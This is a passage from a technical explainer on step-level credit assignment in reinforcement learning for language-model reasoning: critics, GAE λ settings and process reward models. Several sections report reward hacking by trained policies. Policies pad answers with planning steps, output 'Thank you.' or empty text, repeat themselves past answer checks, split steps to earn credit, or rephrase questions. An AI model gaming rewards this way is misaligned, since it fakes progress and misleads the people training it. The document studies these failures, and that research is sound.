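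Shaping can also depart from the guarantee on purpose. *SHAPE* (2026) uses potential-based rewards for language-model reasoning, but with a discount factor that depends on length, to discourage long-winded solutions. If the final reward does not have the same discount, the intermediate terms no longer cancel completely, and the remainder can make shorter solutions score better. An undiscounted change in value would neither reward nor penalize padding. The paper reports higher accuracy with fewer tokens.

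### Does a learned value add any information?

One objection is that a critic trained on final scores can only contain information from those scores. Setlur and colleagues accept a version of this. Adding the policy's own exact advantages to the outcome rewards as step rewards does not change the direction of the average update, because the standard policy gradient already weights actions by their advantages.

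A critic can speed up training. In the example, attempts that begin with A succeed 80% of the time. After subtracting the average reward of 0.5, the trainer credits A with +0.5 in each success and −0.5 in each failure. The average credit is +0.3, the same as A's change in value, but the standard deviation is 0.4, so the trainer would need 16 attempts that begin with A to reduce the standard error to 0.1. A critic that has already learned the two values gives +0.3 every time. It combines the results of earlier attempts and, if it generalizes well, can apply what it learned on one problem to another.

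Sutskever told Patel that he expects value functions to make reinforcement learning more efficient, but that anything they can do "you can do without, just more slowly". This modest claim still matters because slow learning is the main problem with equal credit. For a value function to be worthwhile, it has to save more computation than training the critic uses.

Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* shows that, for several algorithms that learn action values, adding potential-based rewards produces the same updates as starting the action values at the potential. This is another reason to think of shaping as a head start, since the potential supplies a first guess that experience then corrects.

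How the trainer adds up the rewards also matters. The usual policy gradient credits a step with all the rewards that follow it. If those rewards are the changes in value, A gets 0.3 − 0.6 − 0.2 = −0.5 and loses its credit for a good opening. To keep the +0.3, the trainer has to count only the change across that one step. The setting λ allows compromises between these two methods.

New information can come from a different policy. Setlur and colleagues measure progress by the success rate of a second model, which they call the *prover*. A prover is no use if it can solve the problem from any point or if it almost always fails, because in both cases its chance of success barely changes from step to step. Useful provers succeed after good steps and fail after bad ones, and some are weaker than the model being trained.

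In this method, the update for each step includes only that step's own change in the prover's chance of success. The changes therefore don't cancel over the attempt, and the average update can differ from the one that outcome rewards give. This difference lets the policy learn from the prover, but the shaping theorem no longer guarantees that the best policy stays the same. In the paper's experiments, training was five to six times as sample-efficient as with outcome reward models, which suggests that giving up the guarantee can be worthwhile.

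### Small differences between uncertain estimates

A change in value equals an advantage when the values are exact, but a trainer has only estimates, and the difference between two estimates can be mostly error. Suppose a critic's predictions are typically off by 0.05, with independent errors. The difference between two predictions is then typically off by about 0.07, which would hide the effect of a step that changes the chance of success by 0.01. In an attempt of 10,000 tokens, most tokens probably change it by less than that.

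Errors that neighboring states share do less harm. If the critic overestimates every value in the example by 0.1, A still gets +0.3 and the slip still gets −0.6. Only the last step changes, from −0.2 to −0.3, because the trainer subtracts a prediction from an actual reward at that step.

A more serious failure would be a critic that misses the slip. Suppose it predicts 0.7 after the slip instead of 0.2. The slip then gets only −0.1 and the final answer gets −0.7. The changes still add up to −0.5. The telescoping sum guarantees the total for any potential, so the total can't show whether the right step was penalized. Trained critics often miss local changes like this one.

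The analysis in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* also allows for errors in estimated advantages. Its bound on the performance loss increases with the size of the errors and with the horizon, so small errors at each step may matter over a long attempt.

Grouping tokens into steps can help, since a whole line of algebra usually changes the value more than a single token does. Some changes are large even without grouping, such as the drop after the false claim about the zeros of the sine function, and a critic wouldn't need to be very precise to detect them.

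### Are there too many partial solutions to learn from?

*DeepSeek-R1* gives two reasons to doubt that a critic can learn accurate values for long reasoning. It describes a failed attempt at tree search, noting that text generation has an exponentially larger search space than chess and that a value model for fine-grained steps is hard to train. It also argues that the final reward is inherently hard to predict from a partial response when only the outcome is known, especially in long chains, where the model may later revise or contradict what it wrote at the start.

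Patel put this objection to Sutskever, who replied that it showed a "lack of faith in deep learning". Sutskever conceded that learning such a value function might be difficult, but expected deep learning could do it. He offered no experiment to support this prediction, and said that value functions did not then play a prominent role in practice.

A neural network can estimate the values of states even when there are far too many to visit, if it learns which features of a state affect the result. AlphaZero, a system that reached superhuman strength at chess, shogi and Go, used a network to estimate the values of chess positions, and Besta and colleagues cite it as the model for their own value estimates. In mathematics, the features that affect the result can be very small. Two solutions that differ by one minus sign may have very different chances of success, and the critic may need to do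 much of the mathematics itself to detect the difference.

Estimating an attempt's chance of success is different from predicting its result. Mistakes that the model reliably corrects barely lower the value, so an accurate critic's estimate would hardly change after them, even if the critic could not predict which attempts would fail. The critic contributes less in this case because few early steps have an advantage far from zero.

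## Step rewards as a training signal

A critic learns only from final scores, but a step reward can provide additional information. A person or language model that marks a line of algebra as wrong uses mathematical knowledge that a score of 0 or 1 does not contain. This additional information should matter most where final scores are least informative.

### When every attempt fails

If every attempt in a GRPO group fails, each reward equals the group's average, so every token gets a multiplier of zero and the model learns nothing from those attempts. This is common early in training. In *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models*, Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a small agent on simulated household tasks (ALFWorld) and online shopping (WebShop). In the first round, every attempt failed in 9 of 16 ALFWorld groups and 14 of 16 WebShop groups.

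A critic helps little when the policy rarely succeeds. If the policy succeeds once in a thousand attempts, a step that triples its chances raises the value by only 0.002, and a trained critic would probably not detect so small a change. A step judge can identify good steps without any examples of the policy succeeding.

Failed attempts often contain correct steps. In *Save the Good Prefix*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) examined 3,000 failed attempts at mathematics problems. They found that 88% had at least one correct step before the first error, and that these correct steps made up 34% of the attempt on average. They also sampled 32 attempts at each of the 30 problems in AIME 2025, cut the failed ones off just before the first error, and had the model continue 32 times from each cut. For 8 problems that the model had failed all 32 times, at least one continuation reached the right answer.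 Some of those successes may reflect more sampling, since the second stage allowed up to 32 times as many attempts per problem.

In the running example, step labels would mark the opening A as correct and the algebra slip as wrong, so the trainer could reward A and penalize the slip within the same failed attempt. An accurate critic would also make this possible, but only after learning the values of both states.

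### Adding up the scores

Using each PRM score as a reward and training a model to maximize the total can fail badly, even if every score is accurate.

Suppose a PRM gives +1 to a correct step and −1 to a wrong one. A problem needs four difficult steps, and the policy gets each right 80% of the time, so a difficult step earns 0.6 on average. The policy can also write planning steps, such as "First, let me recall the definition", which are never wrong and so always earn +1.

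| What the policy writes | Average total score | Average lowest score | Chance of a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One planning step, then the four difficult steps | 3.4 | −0.18 | 41% |
| Five planning steps and no answer | 5 | 1 | 0% |
| Ten planning steps and no answer | 10 | 1 | 0% |

The policy gets more reward by never attempting the problem, and it can keep increasing its total by planning for longer. An extra reward of 1 for a right answer would raise the first total only to about 3.8.

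Step scores can also make a policy write too little. In *PRPO*, Ding, Lv and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on process scores alone, and its responses shrank to short, meaningless strings. They argue that below-average scores early in a response make the whole opening less likely, and that one good step later can't make up for this.

### Using the lowest score instead

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stop Summation* that summing step scores is the main cause of reward hacking with PRMs. When developers use a PRM to choose among finished solutions, they typically rate each solution by its worst step, but in training they add the scores up. The paper's method, PURE, uses the worst step in training too.

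Let rₜ be the score of step t in a solution with n steps, and let w be the worst step. PURE defines the return of a step, which is the quantity that training tries to increase, as

Gₜ = min(rₜ, …, rₙ) if t ≤ w, and Gₜ = 0 if t > w.

The value of a state is then the expected lowest score rather than the expected total, so it stays within the range of a single score however long the solution is. The implementation multiplies each score rᵢ by the weight exp(−rᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(−rⱼ/T) and then sums the results as usual. At T = 0.1, the setting the researchers used, a step that scores clearly lower than the rest gets nearly all of the weight.

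Here is how the two rules treat a failed attempt with one error, before the trainer subtracts a baseline:

| Step | Score | Return with summing | Return with PURE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan the solution | +1 | 2 | −1 |
| Choose A | +1 | 1 | −1 |
| Make the slip | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Simplify the result correctly | +1 | 1 | 0 |

Summing the step rewards gives the planning step the most credit. PURE gives it none, but it also penalizes the correct opening for the later mistake, so it loses one of the benefits of step rewards. Cheng and colleagues consider this reasonable because a wrong final answer also penalizes correct steps in ordinary training.

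They trained a PRM on the human labels in PRM800K, then trained three models on about 8,000 competition problems. The first model's rewards came only from checks of the final answer, the second's came only from the PRM, with no reference answers, and the third's came from the PRM plus reference answers for a tenth of the problems. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics tests for the best saved version of each model.

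| Model | Before training | Answer checks only | PRM only | PRM and 10% of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 43.8% | 45.6% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 48.3% | 49.3% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.6% | 40.3% | 43.3% |

Training with the PRM alone worked about as well as training with answer checks, and on one test the runs with a PRM needed around 30% as many training steps to reach the same accuracy. But when the scores were summed, training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed at step 25, with or without reference answers. By step 80 its average accuracy was about 30%, well below where it had started.

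The best result in the table is less impressive than it looks because it depends mostly on one small test. The combined setup beat answer checks by 5 points on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but 4.5 of those points came from AMC 2023, a 40-problem test on which it scored 82.5% against 60.0%.

### How PURE still fails

As the table of planning steps shows, the lowest-score rule removes the reward for planning longer, but a policy that never attempts a difficult step still gets a perfect lowest score. Similarly, in the experiments, every run that relied on the PRM alone eventually led to reward hacking. In one run, the process reward kept rising after training step 270 while the share of right answers dropped sharply.

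Cheng and colleagues describe three kinds of hacking:

- With summed scores, the model wrote out its thinking but did not solve the problem.
- With a baseline that penalized responses for having more steps, the model put everything into one enormous step.
- With the PRM as the only reward, the model wrote "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or nothing at all. The PRM reads from left to right, so it scored these openings highly without any way to know that no solution would follow.

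Reference answers for a tenth of the problems prevented the third kind, because an empty response cannot pass an answer check.

Answer checks have weaknesses too. In another run, the researchers doubled the process rewards and kept the answer checks. Training looked normal until step 361, when some long and highly repetitive responses passed the check. By step 365 accuracy had collapsed. Each training step made a single update, so the collapse took only five updates. The PRM could have penalized the repetition, but its training data had no examples of it. Giving these responses a reward of 0 did not help much, because the model learned to repeat itself in ways that the repetition detector missed.

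### Which prover to use

A developer can avoid rewarding easy steps by scoring progress instead of correctness. A planning step that leaves the chance of success unchanged then earns nothing. As described earlier, Setlur and colleagues measure this progress with a second model, the prover. In their method, the multiplier for action a in state s is

Q^π(s,a) + α A^μ(s,a)

where π is the policy, μ is the prover and α sets the weight of the step reward. The first term comes from the final answer and the second is the change in the prover's chance of success.

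Their main theorem gives a lower bound on how much one update improves the policy. It assumes that both terms are exact, that the policy has separate parameters for every state, and that each update is a small natural policy gradient step. The guaranteed improvement grows with the variance of the prover's advantages across the actions the policy tries, and shrinks if the prover tends to favor actions that are bad for the policy. A useful prover therefore separates the policy's good steps from its bad ones more sharply than the policy's own success rate does, and roughly agrees with the policy about which steps are good.

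One way to build such a prover is to sample K attempts from the policy and count a success if any of them is right. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, this *best-of-K* prover succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. It makes progress easier to see on hard problems but harder to see on easy ones. For example, if a good step on a hard problem raises p from 0.05 to 0.10, the prover's chance with K = 4 rises from about 0.19 to 0.34, so the step's reward is 0.16 instead of 0.05. If a step on an easier problem raises p from 0.5 to 0.7, the prover's chance rises only from about 0.94 to 0.99, so the reward is about 0.05 instead of 0.20.

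Progress rewards improved Google's Gemma models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters by 11% and 15% over their starting points, and both scored more than 7% higher than with training on outcomes alone. The 2-billion-parameter model was the better prover for both. Earlier attempts to use automatically labeled PRMs in reinforcement learning had gained only 1 to 2%.

Setlur and colleagues also tried rewarding each step with a strong prover's chance of success after that step, rather than the change in that chance. The policies learned to do nothing but rephrase the question. A strong prover can solve the problem from a restatement, so each restatement earned a high reward.

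The method still lacks a rule for choosing provers as the policy improves. In these runs the prover stayed fixed and the policy soon surpassed it, although the prover's rewards continued to help. Errors in the model that predicts the prover's progress also limit the gains.

### Do step labels make learning easier?

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* argues that final scores need not be a fundamentally poorer source of information than step rewards, even if good step rewards speed up training. Its main theorem, described earlier, shows that when the data has enough coverage, learning from outcomes requires more data by at most a factor polynomial in the horizon. The paper infers that any gap in practice probably comes from the algorithms rather than from the data.

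A theorem in *Save the Good Prefix* seems to conflict with this. It applies to a tree of possible solutions with H steps, in which correct paths are rare. With outcome rewards, a standard algorithm needs at least on the order of 2ᴴ/H attempts to learn a near-optimal policy. With a reward for the correct part of each failed attempt, it needs only on the order of H attempts, ignoring logarithmic factors.

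The two results are compatible because they assume different starting points. Suppose a solution has 20 steps, with one right and one wrong option at each. A policy that guesses succeeds about once in a million attempts. A policy that always succeeds takes the right path a million times as often, so data from the guessing policy covers it poorly, and the first theorem gives only a weak guarantee. With step labels, the learner can get the first choice right after a few attempts, then the second, and so on.

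The value of step labels therefore depends largely on how often the policy already succeeds. If it solves a problem one time in four, final scores provide most of the information needed for training. If it almost never solves the problem, accurate step labels can determine whether it learns at all.

The other result from *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* is that the advantages of any fixed policy are safe step rewards, but they may not be useful. For example, a policy that always fails has advantages of zero everywhere, so using them as step rewards would have no effect on training. The theorem about provers addresses usefulness. Action values lack the safety guarantee, and using them as step rewards can lead to failures like the policies that only rephrased the question.

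### Rewarding the work before the first error

*Save the Good Prefix* uses a PRM only to find the first wrong step in a failed attempt. The researchers argue that the first wrong step is clearly defined, while the right numerical score for a step usually is not. Their method, VPPO, gives a correct attempt a reward of 1. A failed attempt gets 0.5 at the end of its correct opening and nothing afterwards.

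In a group where every attempt fails and the correct opening makes up a third of each, tokens in the openings have a return of 0.5 and the rest have 0. The average return is about 0.17. Subtracting this average gives the openings +0.33 and everything from the first error onward −0.17, whereas GRPO would give every token zero.

The table compares average accuracy on eight mathematics tests. The middle method adds the average PRM score to the final reward.

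| Model | Final answer only (GRPO) | Average PRM score added | VPPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 33.7% | 31.8% | 35.4% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 36.6% | 35.2% | 38.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.9% | 39.8% | 44.8% |

Averaging the scores made all three models worse than using no PRM, while locating the first error improved them by 1.4 to 1.9 points. With VPPO, the 8-billion-parameter model solved 59.9% of AIME problems at least once in 128 attempts, compared with 53.3% with GRPO. This suggests that VPPO preserved some approaches that GRPO would have discouraged.

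An early version of VPPO was open to reward hacking because it identified steps by the labels "Step 1", "Step 2" and so on, which the model wrote itself. The model learned to divide a large faulty step into many small ones, so that more of its text came before the error and earned credit. Liu and colleagues reduced this by withholding the reward from the last part of each correct opening, a stretch as long as the prompt. They say they chose this length empirically.

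PRPO makes use of the full range of PRM scores instead. It divides a response into segments, and the multiplier for each token is

(r − 0.5)/0.289 + (R − R̄)

where r is the PRM's score for the token's segment, between 0 and 1, R is the final reward and R̄ is the group's average final reward. The constants are the mean and standard deviation of a uniform distribution between 0 and 1. Suppose one attempt in four succeeds. A segment with a score of 0.9 in a failed attempt gets 1.38 − 0.25 = 1.13, and a segment with a score of 0.1 in the successful attempt gets −1.38 + 0.75 = −0.63. The PRM can thus outweigh the final answer in both directions. Since no token receives credit for later segments, the scores don't accumulate as they do with summing.

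On 500 competition problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 61.2% when trained with GRPO, 64.4% with PRPO and 64.2% with PURE. These results support adding a PRM to GRPO, but PRPO and PURE differ by only one problem, which is little evidence that either way of adding it is better.

### Step rewards for agents

An agent works in turns, and a program can measure the results of some of them. *Evidence-Based Credit Assignment for Search-Augmented Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that answer questions after up to three searches. Its method, ECA, measures how much the documents found so far help to predict the right answer. A frozen copy of the policy receives only the question and these documents, and the score is the average log-probability it assigns to the tokens of the reference answer. Because the copy does not receive the agent's reasoning, the agent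 cannot raise its score by hinting at an answer there.

The score acts as a potential, and the credit for each search comes from the changes in score from that search onward. Wang and colleagues compared two ways of adding up these changes. ECA-Step first limits each change to between −2 and +2, so that no single document dominates the total. ECA-Horizon adds the unlimited changes, and their sum telescopes to the final score minus the score before the search.

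In the paper's example, three searches change the score by +4, −3 and 0, for a true gain of 1. ECA-Horizon divides this gain by a constant of 6, so the first search gets a credit of 1/6. ECA-Step clips the changes to +2, −2 and 0, which sum to zero, so the first search gets no credit. Clipping can also create credit when there is no net gain, which is the kind of loophole that potential-based shaping closes. For example, changes of +2, +2 and −4 return the score to its starting value, but ECA-Step counts them as +2, +2 and −2 and gives the first search a credit of 1/3.

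| Method | Average accuracy, 3B model | Average accuracy, 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 37.19% | 37.82% |
| RLOO | 35.43% | 40.56% |
| ECA-Step | 38.05% | 41.65% |
| ECA-Horizon | 38.22% | 42.62% |

RLOO compares each attempt with the average of the other attempts in its group and gives no credit to individual steps. It was 2.74 points better than GRPO on the larger model, so not all of ECA-Horizon's 4.80-point lead over GRPO there came from step credit. The telescoping version beat the clipped version on both models, though by only 0.17 points on the smaller one.

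ECA's results also show that a training signal in failed groups is not enough by itself to improve accuracy over GRPO. One variant of ECA-Step credited only the search query, and not the reasoning that led to it. This variant gave nonzero credit in 98.0% of the groups where every attempt failed, compared with 97.8% for ECA-Horizon, but its accuracy was 35.27%, lower than GRPO's.

Search agents can also repeat a search that worked before. ECA gives no positive credit to searches that return nothing new. *EG-GRPO* (2026) uses a language model to check which facts needed for the answer appear in the results, and credits each fact only the first time it appears.

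Fan and colleagues took a more general approach. For every step, they asked Jev 1.13, an existing commercial model that answers yes-or-no questions with probabilities, "did this step make progress toward completing the task?" The trainer compares each probability with the group average and adds the result to the usual advantage. With a 1.5-billion-parameter policy, this raised GRPO's success rate from 66.3% to 90.0% on ALFWorld and from 59.1% to 72.2% on WebShop. The gains were smaller, at 2 to 6 points, for two methods that already gave credit to individual steps.

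These improvements are large, but they depended heavily on how the reward was defined. In one test, a simple rule replaced the model and rewarded any valid action that had an effect and did not repeat an earlier step. The agent responded by looking around and checking its inventory. After 60 rounds, it completed 11.4% of tasks, compared with 37.1% for plain GRPO and 72.1% with the model's judgments. Each result comes from a single run.

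WebShop had a problem much like the one with planning steps. An untrained agent usually buys the wrong product, so purchases got low scores and searches got high ones, and the agent learned to search more and buy less. Fan and colleagues fixed this by comparing purchases only with other purchases and searches only with other searches. The title's claim that credit assignment "has been addressed" is premature after tests in two environments with one small policy. Jev 1.13 also had access to each attempt's outcome, so its judgments were partly hindsight.

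### DeepSeek's objections

DeepSeek tried PRMs while developing R1 and gave them up. *DeepSeek-R1* gives three reasons. First, it is hard to define a fine-grained step in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to determine whether a step is correct, because automatic labels may be poor and human labels don't scale. Third, DeepSeek considers reward hacking inevitable with a PRM, and retraining takes extra resources. It raised the same objections to neural reward models in general. DeepSeek found PRMs useful for ranking finished responses, but judged that their benefits in large-scale training did not justify the extra computation. It added that its failure did not show that PRMs could never work.

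Defining a step is much easier for agents, whose turns have clear boundaries, than for free-form reasoning. PRPO splits reasoning text where the model was most uncertain about the next token. When Ding and colleagues instead split the text at random, accuracy fell from 64.4% to 2.4%, and when they split it into equal parts, accuracy fell to 29.8%. Both results were well below the 49.8% that the model scored without any of this training when given four worked examples.

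Later work has made more progress on judging steps. VPPO needs only the location of the first error, ECA uses a reference answer instead of a judge, and Fan and colleagues used an existing model without giving it any step labels. All of these signals are sometimes wrong. ECA, for example, would undervalue a document that supplies an essential link in a chain of facts without making the final answer more likely.

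The objection about reward hacking has held up best. Cheng and colleagues delayed the hacking but concluded that it was inevitable with a PRM as the only reward, and VPPO needed a fix for the same reason. The successful designs keep the final answer in the reward, which limits the harm from hacking but does not remove the incentive to exploit the step scores.

The resources needed for step rewards now vary widely. VPPO took about 1.1 times as long per training step as GRPO. In Fan and colleagues' household runs, scoring used under 2% of the training time and cost less than $20 per run. PRPO's PRM increased the time per step from 46.8 to 80.8 seconds and ran on eight additional GPUs.

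All of these trained policies had 9 billion parameters or fewer, while DeepSeek's largest had 671 billion. DeepSeek also trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, whereas reward hacking appeared in PURE's PRM-only run after 270.

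## Bias and variance in advantage estimates

Step rewards can lead to reward hacking because they change the quantity that training maximizes. A critic doesn't change that quantity if the trainer only subtracts its predictions from the final reward. The average update then stays the same even if the predictions are badly wrong. If the trainer also uses the predictions in place of the final reward, their errors can push the policy in the wrong direction. The setting λ controls how much the predictions replace the final reward.

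### Two kinds of error

A trainer never has the true policy gradient g, only an estimate ĝ from each rollout. The *bias* of the estimate is E[ĝ] − g, the error that would remain after averaging over any number of rollouts. The *variance* is the average squared distance between ĝ and its own mean. For a batch of B independent rollouts, Wei and colleagues split the average squared error into these two parts:

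‖bias‖² + variance / B

Increasing the batch from 256 rollouts to 1,024 cuts the variance term to a quarter and leaves the bias term unchanged, so which estimate is better depends partly on batch size.

Bias in a gradient estimate does damage when it changes the gradient's direction, but some bias is harmless. For example, an estimate that averages half the true gradient still points in the right direction on average, and the gradient's size has little effect on the updates that common optimizers make.

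### Why a baseline adds no bias

Suppose the trainer subtracts a number b(s) from the reward, and this number does not depend on the action the policy takes in state s. The subtraction changes the average update by this much, apart from the sign:

E[ b(s) ∇ log π(a | s) ] = b(s) Σₐ π(a | s) ∇ log π(a | s)

= b(s) Σₐ ∇π(a | s) = b(s) ∇1 = 0

The first line writes out the average over actions. The second line follows because π ∇ log π equals ∇π and the probabilities add up to 1, so their gradients add up to zero.

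The proof holds even if b(s) is inaccurate. Suppose a single parameter controls the choice between A and B in the running example. A and B are currently equally likely, and ∇ log π is +0.5 for A and −0.5 for B. The table shows the update to this parameter from one attempt.

| Baseline at the start | Average update | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.15 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 (the exact value) | 0.15 | 0.20 |
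| 1 | 0.15 | 0.32 |
| 2 (an impossible success rate) | 0.15 | 0.78 |

A critic that overestimates the value by 0.5 makes the update exactly as noisy as it would be with no baseline. A worse critic only adds more noise, which a larger batch can average away.

A baseline can also use information that the policy doesn't have. Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026), in *Le Critique*, give a sufficient condition for doing this without adding bias, which is that the extra information is independent of the next token given the text so far. The reference answer to a problem, which some critics receive, meets this condition. The attempt's later tokens and final reward do not, because the next token can affect them.

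### How PPO computes advantages

PPO begins with a batch of rollouts from the current policy. A frozen copy of the critic then predicts the value at every token. In this section V(s) means that prediction, which may be wrong. The trainer first computes a one-step prediction error for each action:

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

Here rₜ is the reward for the action, and V is zero once the attempt has ended. With γ = 1, a reward only at the end and an exact critic, these errors equal the changes in value described earlier, which were +0.3, −0.6 and −0.2 in the failed attempt.

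Adding k consecutive temporal-difference errors cancels the predictions in between and leaves V(sₜ₊ₖ) − V(sₜ). This advantage estimate looks k actions ahead and uses the critic's prediction there in place of the final reward. If k reaches the end of the attempt, the sum is R − V(sₜ), which uses the actual reward R and no bootstrapping.

Generalized advantage estimation (GAE), from a 2015 paper by John Schulman and colleagues on control tasks, takes a weighted average of all these estimates. If D actions remain, an estimate that stops k actions ahead gets the weight (1 − λ)λᵏ⁻¹, and the one that reaches the end gets what is left, λᴰ⁻¹. The error δₜ₊ₗ appears in every estimate that looks more than l actions ahead, and the weights of those estimates add up to λˡ. The average is therefore

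Âₜ = δₜ + λδₜ₊₁ + λ²δₜ₊₂ + …

A program can compute this in one pass from the last token to the first, because Âₜ = δₜ + λÂₜ₊₁.

The policy update then raises or lowers each token's probability according to Âₜ. PPO maximizes the average of

min( ρₜÂₜ, clip(ρₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Âₜ )

where ρₜ is the token's new probability divided by its probability when the model sampled it. With ε = 0.2, a common choice, raising the probability of a token with a positive advantage by more than 20% earns nothing further. This limits how far one noisy batch can move the policy.

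The critic learns from the same rollouts as the policy. Many implementations train it to predict Âₜ + V(sₜ), which is the final reward when λ = 1 and otherwise depends partly on the critic's own predictions. An experiment that changes λ may therefore change both the policy's advantages and the critic's targets. The critic can instead be trained with a separate λ, usually 1.

### Where step-by-step credit comes from

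Here are the advantages for the failed attempt, using exact values:

| Step | λ = 1 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose A | −0.5 | −0.05 | +0.3 |
| Make the slip | −0.8 | −0.7 | −0.6 |
| Miss the slip and answer wrongly | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

The calculation for the middle column starts at the bottom with −0.2. The slip's entry is then −0.6 + 0.5 × (−0.2) = −0.7, and A's is 0.3 + 0.5 × (−0.7) = −0.05.

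At λ = 1, the advantage estimates differ from step to step only because the baseline does. Since the critic's predictions lie between 0 and 1, every step in a failed attempt gets a negative estimate and every step in a successful attempt gets a positive one. The estimate for the opening A is +0.3 only when averaged over many attempts. To credit A within this one failed attempt, the trainer has to use the critic's prediction of 0.8 in place of the reward of 0 that followed.

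That prediction is not a baseline, because it depends on which action the policy took. The proof above doesn't cover it, and if it is wrong, the average update can be wrong too. Take again the critic that predicts 0.7 after the slip instead of 0.2 and is otherwise exact. The slip's true advantage is −0.6. Over many attempts that include the slip, some of which recover, the trainer would compute:

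| λ | Average credit for the slip | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.6 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | −0.35 | 0.2 |
| 0 | −0.1 | 0 |

At λ = 0, critic error biases the advantage estimate, and averaging over more attempts does not remove the bias. At λ = 1, the estimate is correct on average but varies a lot between attempts. Bootstrapping from the critic's value predictions provides step-by-step credit within a single attempt, but it also introduces the bias from critic error. Venkatraman and colleagues point out that any λ would give an unbiased update if the critic were exact.

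### Why the usual λ fails on long chains

The usual default is λ = 0.95, according to *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025). It suits short responses better than long ones. The formula for Âₜ multiplies the error that contains the final reward by λ raised to the number of tokens still to come. For a token 100 places from the end, this weight is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.006. For a token 1,000 places from the end, it is about 5 × 10⁻²³, so the final reward has no measurable effect on that token's advantage. Raising λ to 0.99 helps little, since 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.00004.

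The sum 1 + λ + λ² + … equals 1/(1 − λ), which is roughly how many later tokens affect an advantage estimate. At λ = 0.95 this is 20 tokens, perhaps one line of algebra, so an early token's credit depends on how the critic's prediction changes over the next line or so. This would be ideal if the critic were exact, but a real critic's change over a single line may be mostly error.

The final reward can still reach early tokens indirectly, through the critic's training. But if the critic's targets also use λ = 0.95, the targets for early tokens contain almost none of the final reward either. In *VAPO*, which presents a ByteDance training method, Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025) warn that the critic then learns almost entirely from its own biased predictions.

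*What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* reports that PPO with the usual settings failed on tasks that need long reasoning. Responses became much shorter and less accurate. The usual settings also included starting the critic from a reward model, so λ was not the only possible cause.

### Matching λ to the length of the attempt

*VAPO* replaced the fixed setting with one that depends on the length of the attempt, H:

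λ = 1 − 1/(αH)

The number of tokens that an advantage looks ahead, 1/(1 − λ), is then αH, a fixed fraction or multiple of the length. At the first token, the final reward has a weight of about

(1 − 1/(αH))ᴴ ≈ e^(−1/α)

which hardly depends on H. With α = 0.5, for example, λ is 0.998 for an attempt of 1,000 tokens and 0.9998 for one of 10,000. In both cases the reward keeps a weight of about 0.14 at the first token, and more at every later one. The formula needs αH to be greater than 1.

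*VAPO* used α = 0.05, which gives the final reward a weight of e⁻²⁰, or about 2 × 10⁻⁹, at the first token, so the reward still had essentially no direct effect there. In a response of 10,000 tokens, however, the window for each advantage grew from 20 tokens to about 500. The method scored 60 on AIME 2024 with length-adaptive λ and 45 without it.

Researchers have since chosen settings that keep much more of the reward at the first token. Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, settled on α = 0.4, which keeps about 0.08 of it. Wei and colleagues tried α = 0.1, 0.5 and 1.5, and the largest keeps 0.51. Prignano, Cirillo and colleagues (2026), in *Limite 1B*, set λ = 0.5^(1/L), where L is the response length, so that half the reward always remains at the first token. They used this in the last training stage of a small mathematics model, with responses of up to 126,976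 tokens, a length at which λ is about 0.9999945.

### What experiments say about λ

The simplest response to the problem is to set λ = 1 and use the critic only as a baseline. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Open-Reasoner-Zero* with otherwise ordinary PPO. Their 32-billion-parameter model scored 48.1% on the AIME 2024 and needed a tenth as many training steps as a model that DeepSeek had trained from the same starting point with GRPO, which scored 47.0%. The training reward rose quickly at λ = 1 and settled near 0.8, whereas at λ = 0.95 it rose slowly and fluctuated, and the response length became unstable. They also kept the discount factor γ at 1, because a lower value penalized long responses.

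*DeepSeek-R1* reports a similar comparison on competition mathematics, using a model with 16 billion parameters, 2.4 billion of them active per token. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at λ = 0.95 and came close to it at λ = 1. Part of the case against using critics in 2025 was therefore based on results with the default λ of 0.95, which was badly suited to long responses.

Both comparisons covered only λ = 0.95 and λ = 1. At 0.95 an advantage depends mostly on the next 20 or so tokens, while at 1 it depends on the whole attempt. Venkatraman and colleagues argue that such coarse comparisons miss the range that matters. On a mixture of reasoning puzzles with a limit of 8,192 tokens, they compared λ = 1 with λ = 0.999888, which keeps 40% of the final reward's weight at the first token of a full-length response. The lower setting clearly improved the policy's reward, both with an ordinary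 critic and with one that received the reference answer. This is the best evidence here that a little bootstrapping helps, but it comes from only two runs per setting on a 4-billion-parameter model.

Qi and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 problems that it could already solve at least sometimes. This was a test of stability, since a sound method should reach nearly 100% on such problems. After the researchers had fixed several faults in the critic's training, they compared three settings:

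| Setting for the policy | Training reward | Accuracy on AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.99 | Rose fastest | Peaked, then declined clearly |
| λ = 1 | Rose more slowly | No such decline |
| Length-adaptive, α = 0.4 | Rose faster than at λ = 1 | Less decline than at 0.99 |

With λ = 0.99, the model learned the training problems faster than with any other setting, even though the final reward has a weight of only about 2 × 10⁻⁹ at a token 2,000 places from the end. The training signal for early tokens must therefore have come almost entirely from the critic. The same setting had made training unstable before the repairs, so a low λ seems to fail because the critic is inaccurate, not only because the reward fades. A better critic can make lower settings usable.

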